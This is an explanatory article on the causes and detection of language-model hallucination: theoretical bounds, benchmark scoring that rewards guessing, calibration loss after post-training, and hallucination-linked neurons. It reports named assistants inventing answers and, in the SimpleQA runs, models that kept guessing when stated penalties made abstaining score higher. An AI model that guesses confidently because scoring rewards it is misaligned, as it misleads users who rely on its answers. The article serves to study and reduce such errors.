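Kalai and Vempala first connected singletons with hallucination, in a paper they circulated in 2023. Their version has no questions and no "I don't know". The model simply produces statements, such as one saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model would invent about half of those it writes. With 99% probability, Kalai and Vempala show, the hallucination rate is at least

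singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Their miscalibration term is stricter than δ, because it compares the model with the text at every level of probability. The later proof needs only one threshold, and it adds questions and abstentions. The earlier theorem also relies on a "regularity" assumption, which in its simplest form means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

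The probability a model gives to statements outside its training data may matter more than its calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, call this probability innovation. Working within Kalai and Vempala's framework, they prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must have innovated, because all the training statements are true. On this account, calibration leads to hallucination because a calibrated model has to innovate when the missing mass is large. This fits the overconfident birthday model, which was badly calibrated and still nearly always wrong.

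One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training data grow and eventually guarantees nothing, but Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on the amount of data. Extra text alone therefore can't eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

However, these results imply that a model can almost never state something true that it hasn't read. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this follows from assuming that true statements are extremely rare and that unseen ones all look alike. These assumptions are reasonable for facts about sandwiches and birthdays, but clearly wrong for mathematics, where AI models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

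Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Among the frontier statements a model generates, the ratio of true ones (discoveries) to false ones must then lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per falsehood. In experiments on materials and gene regulation, models fine-tuned on data with more singletons correctly predicted more results from after their knowledge cutoffs. Reducing the singleton rate to prevent hallucination could therefore also reduce correct predictions in subjects where good guesses are valuable.

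### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, giving an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They drew 10,000 rows for each training set, varying the amount of repetition, and had each model generate 10,000 rows. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false rows rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

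Given the theorem, we would expect a rise to nearly 100% for a perfectly calibrated model. But miscalibration increased along with the singleton rate, and greater miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem, though it isn't a strict test of the formula. Miao and Kearns found that effect sizes varied considerably between models and datasets, and they used the formula as a guide to the direction of the effects.

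They then fine-tuned four transformers, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on biographies of invented people. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower.

The theorem also allows a poorly calibrated model to hallucinate less, so Miao and Kearns tried to cause miscalibration deliberately. They took the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, and repeated a random 5% of its training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same as before the change, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it.

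The timing of the repetition had the opposite effect in GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots. Late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. The theorem can't explain the difference because it gives only a minimum error rate, which a larger δ lowers whether the model has become more cautious or more confident in its mistakes.

These experiments support a general link between rare facts and hallucination, but they used small models and simple, artificial data. The transformers had also already been pretrained, so the experiments tested the next-token loss during fine-tuning. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory.

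### Where the proofs stop

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions come from the same source as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these conditions fail. Other assumptions limit what the theorem covers.

If every fact in a category appears many times, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem gives no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of national capitals, which models rarely get wrong. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about repeated facts, or about systematic ones such as 572 < 120523, which follow a rule that a model can learn.

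Models may also get facts wrong that appear repeatedly in their training data. Books and articles usually appear many times, in reference lists, CVs and online indexes, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The *Nature* version suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton theorem also doesn't cover Ravichander and colleagues' finding that models got US senators' colleges wrong even though the information was often in the training data. The theorem therefore explains one kind of hallucination, and that kind's share of the total depends on how many of the facts people ask about are rare.

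That share is hard to measure. The 20% in the example is hypothetical, and Kalai and Vempala note that developers usually remove duplicate documents before training. This can make a repeated fact look like a singleton, and the singleton rate would then overstate how much the model has missed. The Good–Turing estimate is reliable only when the examples are independent draws from the source.

The most important limit on the theorem is that a model can avoid errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' counterexample, a database and calculator that otherwise outputs "I don't know", never errs. Suppose a model has memorised every answer in its training data, answers those questions as often as the text does, and says "I don't know" to all others. It abstains on unseen questions that the text would sometimes have answered, and this mismatch makes its δ equal to the missing mass. Subtracting δ cancels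 the singleton rate, so the theorem's minimum error rate falls to about zero.

A model can therefore know everything in its training data and never hallucinate, as long as it says "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in the text. The next-token loss penalises this, so a base model is unlikely to do it. Post-training can optimise for something else, but it may also discourage abstention if its scoring rewards guesses. In OpenAI's article about the paper, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models "can abstain when uncertain".

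Next-token training matters to the argument only because it makes δ small, and any other method that minimised the same loss on whole texts would do so too. The main bound holds for any model, however it was made, and the Good–Turing estimate depends only on the sample of text. The proofs therefore support the claim that density estimation causes hallucination, whether or not the model is trained to predict one token at a time.

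### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue much more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model must hallucinate, regardless of its training. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version before disputing its practical importance. Every language model is a computer program, and in principle one can list all such programs as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and list all possible questions too. One can then define the correct answer to the first question as anything other than h₁'s output. For the next two questions, one defines the correct answers so that h₁ gets the first wrong and h₂ gets the second wrong. The three after those do the same for h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the pattern continues. Every model in the list then gets infinitely many questions wrong.

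The "truth" in this proof is artificial, built to disagree with each model in turn. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more natural case, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a language model got only finitely many cases wrong, a programmer could add a table of the right answers to those cases and have a program that solved the halting problem. Since no such program can exist, the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases. Mohsin and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because users ask whether loops in their code will terminate.

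In both proofs, "I don't know" counts as a failure. If it were always an acceptable answer, a program that output nothing else would never hallucinate, and the theorems would be false. They show only that no model can answer every question correctly. Under the definition of hallucination used here, a model that answers "I don't know" when asked whether a loop will end has not hallucinated. The computability results therefore don't contradict the database counterexample.

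Suzuki and colleagues reply that an infinite number of errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose users ask the first question on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users would encounter an error less than once in a million questions. They prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs are, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm rather than computability.

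This is a convincing reply to the computability argument, but a weaker one to the argument about singletons. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text is a fair sample from the right source, and the errors in their theorem arise because the sample is finite. Suzuki and colleagues set the theorem aside, misdescribing it as a result about training data whose distribution differs from the real world's. The two results are compatible, since the missing mass can shrink as the sample grows. The difficulty is how much data would be enough. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural datasets, a constant fraction of the people or things mentioned appear exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. Developers would then keep finding new rare facts as they collected more text.

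Neither computability proof involves a training objective. Both apply equally to a model trained on next tokens and to a hand-written program, so they can't help explain why pretraining in particular would cause hallucination.

### Breadth against validity

A third group of results concerns learning from valid examples alone. As Das and Srivastava describe it, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) consider a learner that sees strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Work from the 1960s had shown that such a learner can't always identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid. Taken alone, this result is optimistic, because it means a model can go beyond its training data without making errors.

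A learner that avoids errors may also miss valid output. Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8, 16 and 32. The rule could be powers of two, multiples of four or even numbers. A cautious learner continues with 64, which is valid under all three rules. But if the rule is multiples of four, a learner this cautious will never produce 12. A learner that does try 12 will be wrong if the rule is powers of two. Kalai and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan, together with Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), for a general form of this trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

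These theorems are closer to pretraining than the computability results, because ordinary pretraining text also consists of examples to imitate, with no labels marking what is false. But they do not depend on the next-token loss and would apply to any other way of learning from the same examples. They also give no error rate for a real model, and they assume that the learner gets no feedback on its mistakes, which is no longer true once post-training penalises wrong answers.

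## How fine-tuning and test scores reward guessing

An assistant need not keep the errors of its base model, because developers can reward "I don't know" in post-training. Pretraining alone therefore can't explain why finished assistants still invent facts. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors persist because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

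### Why abstaining never wins

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess scores, on average, its probability of being right. A model with no information about a birthday can expect 1/365 of a point for naming a date. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer, abstaining never gives the highest expected score. Some plausible response must earn the point, and there are finitely many of them, so at least one has a positive chance. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

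This result concerns the best strategy for a test, and it affects a model only through how developers use the scores. They may use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights directly. They also choose training data, designs and finished models partly by benchmark results, so they may reject a method that makes a model more cautious even if nobody trains on the test. In their article for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

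The pressure to guess is strongest where guesses are often right. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a guessed date scores zero 364 times in 365, the same as "I don't know", so the reward barely favours guessing. But it doesn't discourage guessing either, and a base model already tends to state a date. Training on questions where guesses are right more often could also make the model more likely to guess birthdays.

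### The survey of ten benchmarks

To see how common this grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four public leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included the science exam GPQA, two sets of competition mathematics, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Guessing may still score higher than "I don't know" on WildBench, because a reply that doesn't help the user is supposed to get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations is supposed to get 5 or 6.

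The nine-out-of-ten figure probably overstates how many of these tests reward false claims. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and SWE-bench checks whether a software patch works, so a bad patch is a failed task rather than a hallucination. The survey also covers only the most prominent tests. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, has hundreds of others, including a bias test on which "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

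Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which is based on the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues explain that this can't be used as a hallucination rate, because a model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

### Deducting points for errors

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose an error costs L points, and the model's chance of being right is p. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set this threshold at a chosen confidence t, the tester makes the penalty

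L = t/(1 − t)

The table shows what a model that is 60% sure can expect from answering.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain and score 0. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering under a penalty of 2, but lose 0.2 under a penalty of 3. The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent scheme in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention the threshold t. The model that is 60% sure would then average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining.

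Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should include the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. Without it, no model can do best both when an error loses nothing and when it loses nine points, unless the model is always right. When the question gives a confidence threshold t, the best policy is to answer only if the chance of being right exceeds t. They call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

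They also want the main benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers pay little attention to separate hallucination tests. They concede that leaving the rule unstated has the advantage of matching ordinary use, since users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess too freely in ordinary conversation.

### Four leading models on SimpleQA

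The *Nature* version adds an experiment from February 2026, in which Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions at default settings. They first mentioned no scoring rule, then added a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point.

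| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

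Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The check now improved every model's score at every threshold. At a threshold of 0, where abstaining has no benefit, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. Abstaining still lowers accuracy, but when the scoring rule is stated, a developer can use abstention where it raises the score and turn it off elsewhere.

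Stating the scoring rule also changed the models' behaviour without the check. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told in the prompt that only correct answers counted. This suggests that ordinary accuracy scores can understate what a cautious model knows.

Kalai and colleagues also reran the SimpleQA comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. When the instructions stated no rule, o4-mini again got more questions right, 20.6% against 16.0%. When they told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got more right, 21.8% against 20.2%. Its abstention rate fell by about 62 percentage points. Roughly 6 of those points became right answers and 56 became wrong ones, so most of the abstentions it gave up had been well judged.

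Without the check, all four leading models scored below zero when the penalty for an error rose to 3 or 9 points, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but still answered too often. The models had been told the scoring rules, so hidden rules alone don't explain the guessing. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right or they failed to act on their estimates. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show whether new scoring rules would lead developers to build models that hallucinate less.

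### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Right-or-wrong rewards may partly cause the overconfidence. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes one answer 60% likely and another 40%. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives the answers those same probabilities. But if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the first answer. It is then right 60% of the time, compared with 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% if it samples its answer at 60% and 40%. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability for the first answer towards 100%, though that answer is still only 60% likely to be right.

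OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 fit this account, but they came from multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested open-ended answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. In more than 650 evaluations of models with up to about 70 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

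*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration to post-training in general, including supervised fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest a narrower cause. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with preference tuning as well. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning, unlike preference tuning, uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which favours accurate probabilities. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result matches the theory.

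Written reasoning can also worsen calibration. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 sampled answers differed from it. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. It can't do this on a hard problem until it has worked through the steps.

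*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards improved its accuracy, but also raised its average confidence on a competition test from about 0.88 to above 0.98, even when its answers were wrong. Its confidence also varied less between answers, which made it less useful for telling good answers from bad ones.

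Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't solve this. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models mostly state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers, even after training that explicitly rewards calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems, but average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

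The models in these studies became overconfident, and an overconfident model has less basis for deciding when to abstain. Poorer calibration does not by itself mean more hallucination, since a model can also become poorly calibrated by abstaining more.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning appears to preserve calibration, but it can cause errors in another way. If the example answers contain facts the base model doesn't know, the model may learn to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly, and that as they learned them, they hallucinated more about facts they had already known. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later controlled studies that found more hallucination in long answers and after training on ordinary instruction data.

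Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the original result and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it never got right. They tested it on other questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed stable.

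One explanation, which Kaplan and colleagues call behavioural, is that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer regardless of what it knows. Another is that new facts use up limited storage, and a third is that learning a new fact disturbs similar ones. To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names but by no more than 4 with a million codes, although the model had learned just as many unfamiliar facts.

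With 10,000 facts, the loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of names that were part word and part code, and 10.3 for realistic names. The loss was larger for kinds of names whose internal vectors in the base model were more similar to those for real cities. In Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two places' vectors.

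This is good evidence that interference causes the forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the behavioural explanation, because the test questions all concerned facts that the model had known. A model that has learned to answer everything would show this mainly on questions whose answers it never knew, where it could have abstained.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), from Huawei's translation centre, proposes a different mechanism. In its experiments with invented biographies, learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the key name in a question. Hallucination rose most when every fact of one type was new, even if the training data also contained plenty of familiar facts. Kaplan and colleagues found almost the same forgetting when they froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers. The forgetting therefore does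 not require changes to the attention weights, although attention can still shift when the vectors it receives change.

Kaplan and colleagues largely avoided this damage by adding a term to the loss that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. The drop shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The damage was also smaller with more realistic data. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset, factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 below the base model's.

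### Errors that better grading would leave

Benchmark grading can't explain why base models make errors, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to pretraining. Grading encourages guessing after pretraining, but a developer willing to accept a lower accuracy score can still build a cautious model. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions at a time when most leading benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining.

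Liu and colleagues object that abstention doesn't correct a false picture of the world. In their example, an AI agent fails to register the "Submit" button on a web page. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it doesn't know how to finish the task. This avoids a false statement, but the task still fails. They reserve the word "hallucination" for mistaken beliefs, and class a confident answer from a model that "may know it is uncertain" as an incentive error. Under the definition used here, a false answer is a hallucination in either case, and abstaining prevents it but doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

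A confident false belief is harder to deal with, because abstaining would lower the model's expected score. If a model is 95% confident in a popular misconception, and a correct answer earns 1 point while an error loses 9, then by its own estimate stating the misconception gains 0.5 points on average. Consistency checks can also miss such beliefs, since the model may give the same wrong answer twice. In the SimpleQA experiment, between 9% and 20% of answers were still wrong after the check.

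## How hallucination-linked neurons were found

Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for signs of error inside a model instead of comparing its answers with one another. In December 2025 they reported that a small set of feed-forward neurons, which they named H-neurons, can be used to predict whether an answer is a hallucination.

### Collecting right and wrong answers

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions with short answers. The model answered each question ten times, with random sampling at temperature 1. Gao and colleagues kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever saying "I don't know". They wanted consistent behaviour because a single wrong answer may be due to chance. If the model had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it would get all ten answers right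 only 35% of the time.

"Always wrong" still covers different kinds of error. A model that guesses a new date each time for an unknown birthday has a 97% chance of being wrong ten times out of ten, while a model that has learned a popular misconception will give the same wrong answer all ten times. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors that a model keeps repeating from errors that turn up occasionally among many others, and reports that classifiers could predict the type of error from a model's internal activity. The filter also drops questions that the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right, which probably excludes many of the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions.

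The filter also removes abstentions, so the classifier learned to separate right answers from wrong ones without any examples of a model admitting ignorance. Questions that a model always gets right are probably about better-known people and places than those it always gets wrong, so a neuron that responds to obscure names could predict errors on these questions without helping to cause them.

GPT-4o then marked the tokens in each response that state the answer. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city," GPT-4o marks only "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues had found that internal signs of error are strongest at these tokens.

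### The CETT score

The next step was to measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. Neuron j adds aⱼvⱼ, its activation times its output weights, to the block's total output h, and its score is

CETTⱼ = ‖aⱼvⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose a block has only three neurons, which contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 4). The output is (0, 4), which has length 4, so the scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.

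In the example, the three scores add up to 2.5, so a score isn't a true fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron, although Gao and colleagues describe it that way. The first two neurons score 0.75 each even though they cancel each other out. The score also ignores the sign of the activation, so a neuron would score the same if it pushed the output equally hard in the opposite direction. And because h is in the denominator, a neuron's score can rise when other neurons contribute less.

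Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", in *ReLU² Wins* to find out how many weak neurons a computer could skip to save work. They added up the outputs of all neurons below some threshold and divided the length of that sum by the length of the full output. In LLaMA-2-7B, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2 and lowered performance by about 1%. Gao and colleagues later applied the same ratio to one neuron at a time.

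They preferred CETT to the raw activation because a very active neuron with small output weights has little effect on the rest of the network. For detection, the choice seems to make little difference. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, built detectors for four models that answered medical questions. Detectors using CETT and detectors using a simpler activation value almost always had AUROCs within 0.003 of each other. But the two measures ranked different neurons highest, with only one to four neurons in common between their top 50 lists in each model.

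For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT score twice, once over the answer tokens and once over all the other tokens. Gemma-3-4B, for example, has 34 layers with 10,240 feed-forward neurons each, so each response produces two lists of 348,160 averages.

### Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty

Gao and colleagues used these lists to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each neuron a weight. If xⱼ is the average score of neuron j and θⱼ its weight, the classifier computes z = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … and estimates the probability of a hallucination as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A positive weight means that a larger contribution from the neuron makes a hallucination more likely, according to the classifier. Training minimises

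prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. It makes most of the weights exactly zero, because it rises by λ per unit of weight, however small the weight is. A neuron gets a nonzero weight only if moving its weight slightly away from zero reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty.

To see the effect in a simplified case, suppose a single neuron's best weight without a penalty is b, and a weight of θ raises the error by (θ − b)²/2. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5, the best weight is b − 0.5 if b is above 0.5, and zero if b is between 0 and 0.5. A neuron with b = 0.8 therefore gets a weight of 0.3, and one with b = 0.3 gets zero. The common alternative, an L2 penalty, is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is very small near zero. With an L2 penalty of 0.5θ²/2, the two neurons get weights of about 0.53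 and 0.2, so neither is removed.

When several neurons carry the same information, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, because the others barely reduce the error further. If two neurons were exact copies, the penalty would be the same whether one received all the weight or they shared it, so the choice between them would be arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* points out that statisticians have long known of this weakness, which means that a sparse set of neurons can predict well without being the only set that would. The replication tested for this problem by looking for unselected neurons with similar activity and by repeating the selection on resampled data, checks that the original study lacked.

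Gao and colleagues define the H-neurons as those with positive weights. The sign of a weight depends on how the training examples are labelled, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In the text, hallucinated answers are the positive class, but the printed formula labels faithful responses 1 and hallucinatory ones 0. Another sentence describes the target as neurons that are more active on faithful outputs. If the formula were right, positive weights would mark neurons associated with true answers. The instructions for the published code also treat hallucinated answers as the positive class, so the formula is probably a misprint.

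### A side effect of the labels

Each response supplies two training examples, one for its answer tokens and one for its other tokens. With one response per question, that makes 4,000 examples. The 1,000 from hallucinated answers are positive, and the rest are negative. Gao and colleagues included the 1,000 negatives from true answers to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim, and the 2,000 from other tokens to exclude neurons involved in general writing.

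With this arrangement, the classifier can still give a positive weight to a neuron that has nothing to do with truth. Suppose a neuron is active on every answer token, true or false, and inactive elsewhere. When it is active, the chance that the example is positive is 50%, compared with 25% overall, which favors a positive weight. Used alone, the neuron would reach an AUROC of 0.83 on the training labels. It would score 0.5, the same as chance, in the later tests because they used only answer tokens.

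Some of the H-neurons may simply mark answers, whether true or false. Such neurons can't explain the detection results, but suppressing them could affect true answers as well as false ones. The code's instructions recommend comparing hallucinated answers with true answers only, for anyone who just wants the most accurate detector. That fits the possibility that some H-neurons mark answers in general, since those neurons wouldn't help a classifier trained that way.

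### How well the neurons predict errors

Gao and colleagues tested six models, two each from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the detectors only on TriviaQA, then tested them on other TriviaQA questions, NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and questions about invented things. In testing, the models answered each question only once, so the tests also included questions that a model gets right some of the time. This made the tests harder than the training task and closer to ordinary use.

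For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. For Gemma-3-27B, the classifier using H-neurons labelled 83.6% of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 65.2% using random neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports that H-neuron classifiers in the original study outperformed random-neuron classifiers by about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open. The BioASQ result is notable because the H-neuron classifiers were trained on general quiz questions, not biomedical ones.

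The method failed in at least one case. On questions about invented things, predictions from Llama-3.1-8B's H-neurons were correct 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for random neurons. This weakens the claim that the neurons generalise across all kinds of hallucination, particularly because invented things are the clearest example of something a model can't know about.

The accuracy figures also come from test sets with equal numbers of true and hallucinated answers. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were hallucinations, a detector that was right 83.6% of the time on both kinds of answer would flag about 84 hallucinations and 148 true answers, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. Vankadaru and colleagues tested their detector on Llama-3.1-8B, which hallucinated on 21% of their medical questions. When they set the detector to catch 80% of the hallucinations, 47% of the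 answers it flagged were hallucinations.

### How the penalty sets the number of neurons

In Gemma-3-4B, about 35 feed-forward neurons are H-neurons, which is 0.10 per thousand, or roughly one per layer. The more general figure of less than 0.1% would mean up to 348 neurons in this model and 458 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons each.

These numbers depend on the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the one that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's own performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included the TriviaQA score to leave out neurons that the model needs for other purposes. Under this rule, they would choose a smaller set of neurons over a larger one that detected hallucinations 2 points better if suppressing the larger set lowered the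 model's TriviaQA score by 3 points more.

The selection rule makes sense for someone planning to suppress the neurons, but it favours small sets, since suppressing fewer neurons usually does less damage. The number of neurons selected therefore doesn't measure how many carry information about hallucination. Good TriviaQA performance after suppression is also partly a result of this rule.

Studies that chose the penalty differently found different numbers of neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* used a fixed penalty and somewhat different training data, and found nine neurons in Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA. Vankadaru and colleagues applied an L1 penalty to a single layer and kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer. They had about 21,000 questions per model, and more data lets a classifier use weaker signals.

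The size of the training set also limits how many neurons the classifier selects. An L1-penalised classifier generally needs no more non-zero weights than it has training examples. With 4,000 examples, it would select at most about 1.1% of Gemma-3-4B's neurons even if every neuron carried some information, so some sparsity was certain. The 35 H-neurons are far below that limit, so the limit can't explain why so few were selected.

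Detection doesn't seem to depend on the suppression rule. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) chose the penalty by AUROC alone and got an average AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA across five models.

### Random neurons as a comparison

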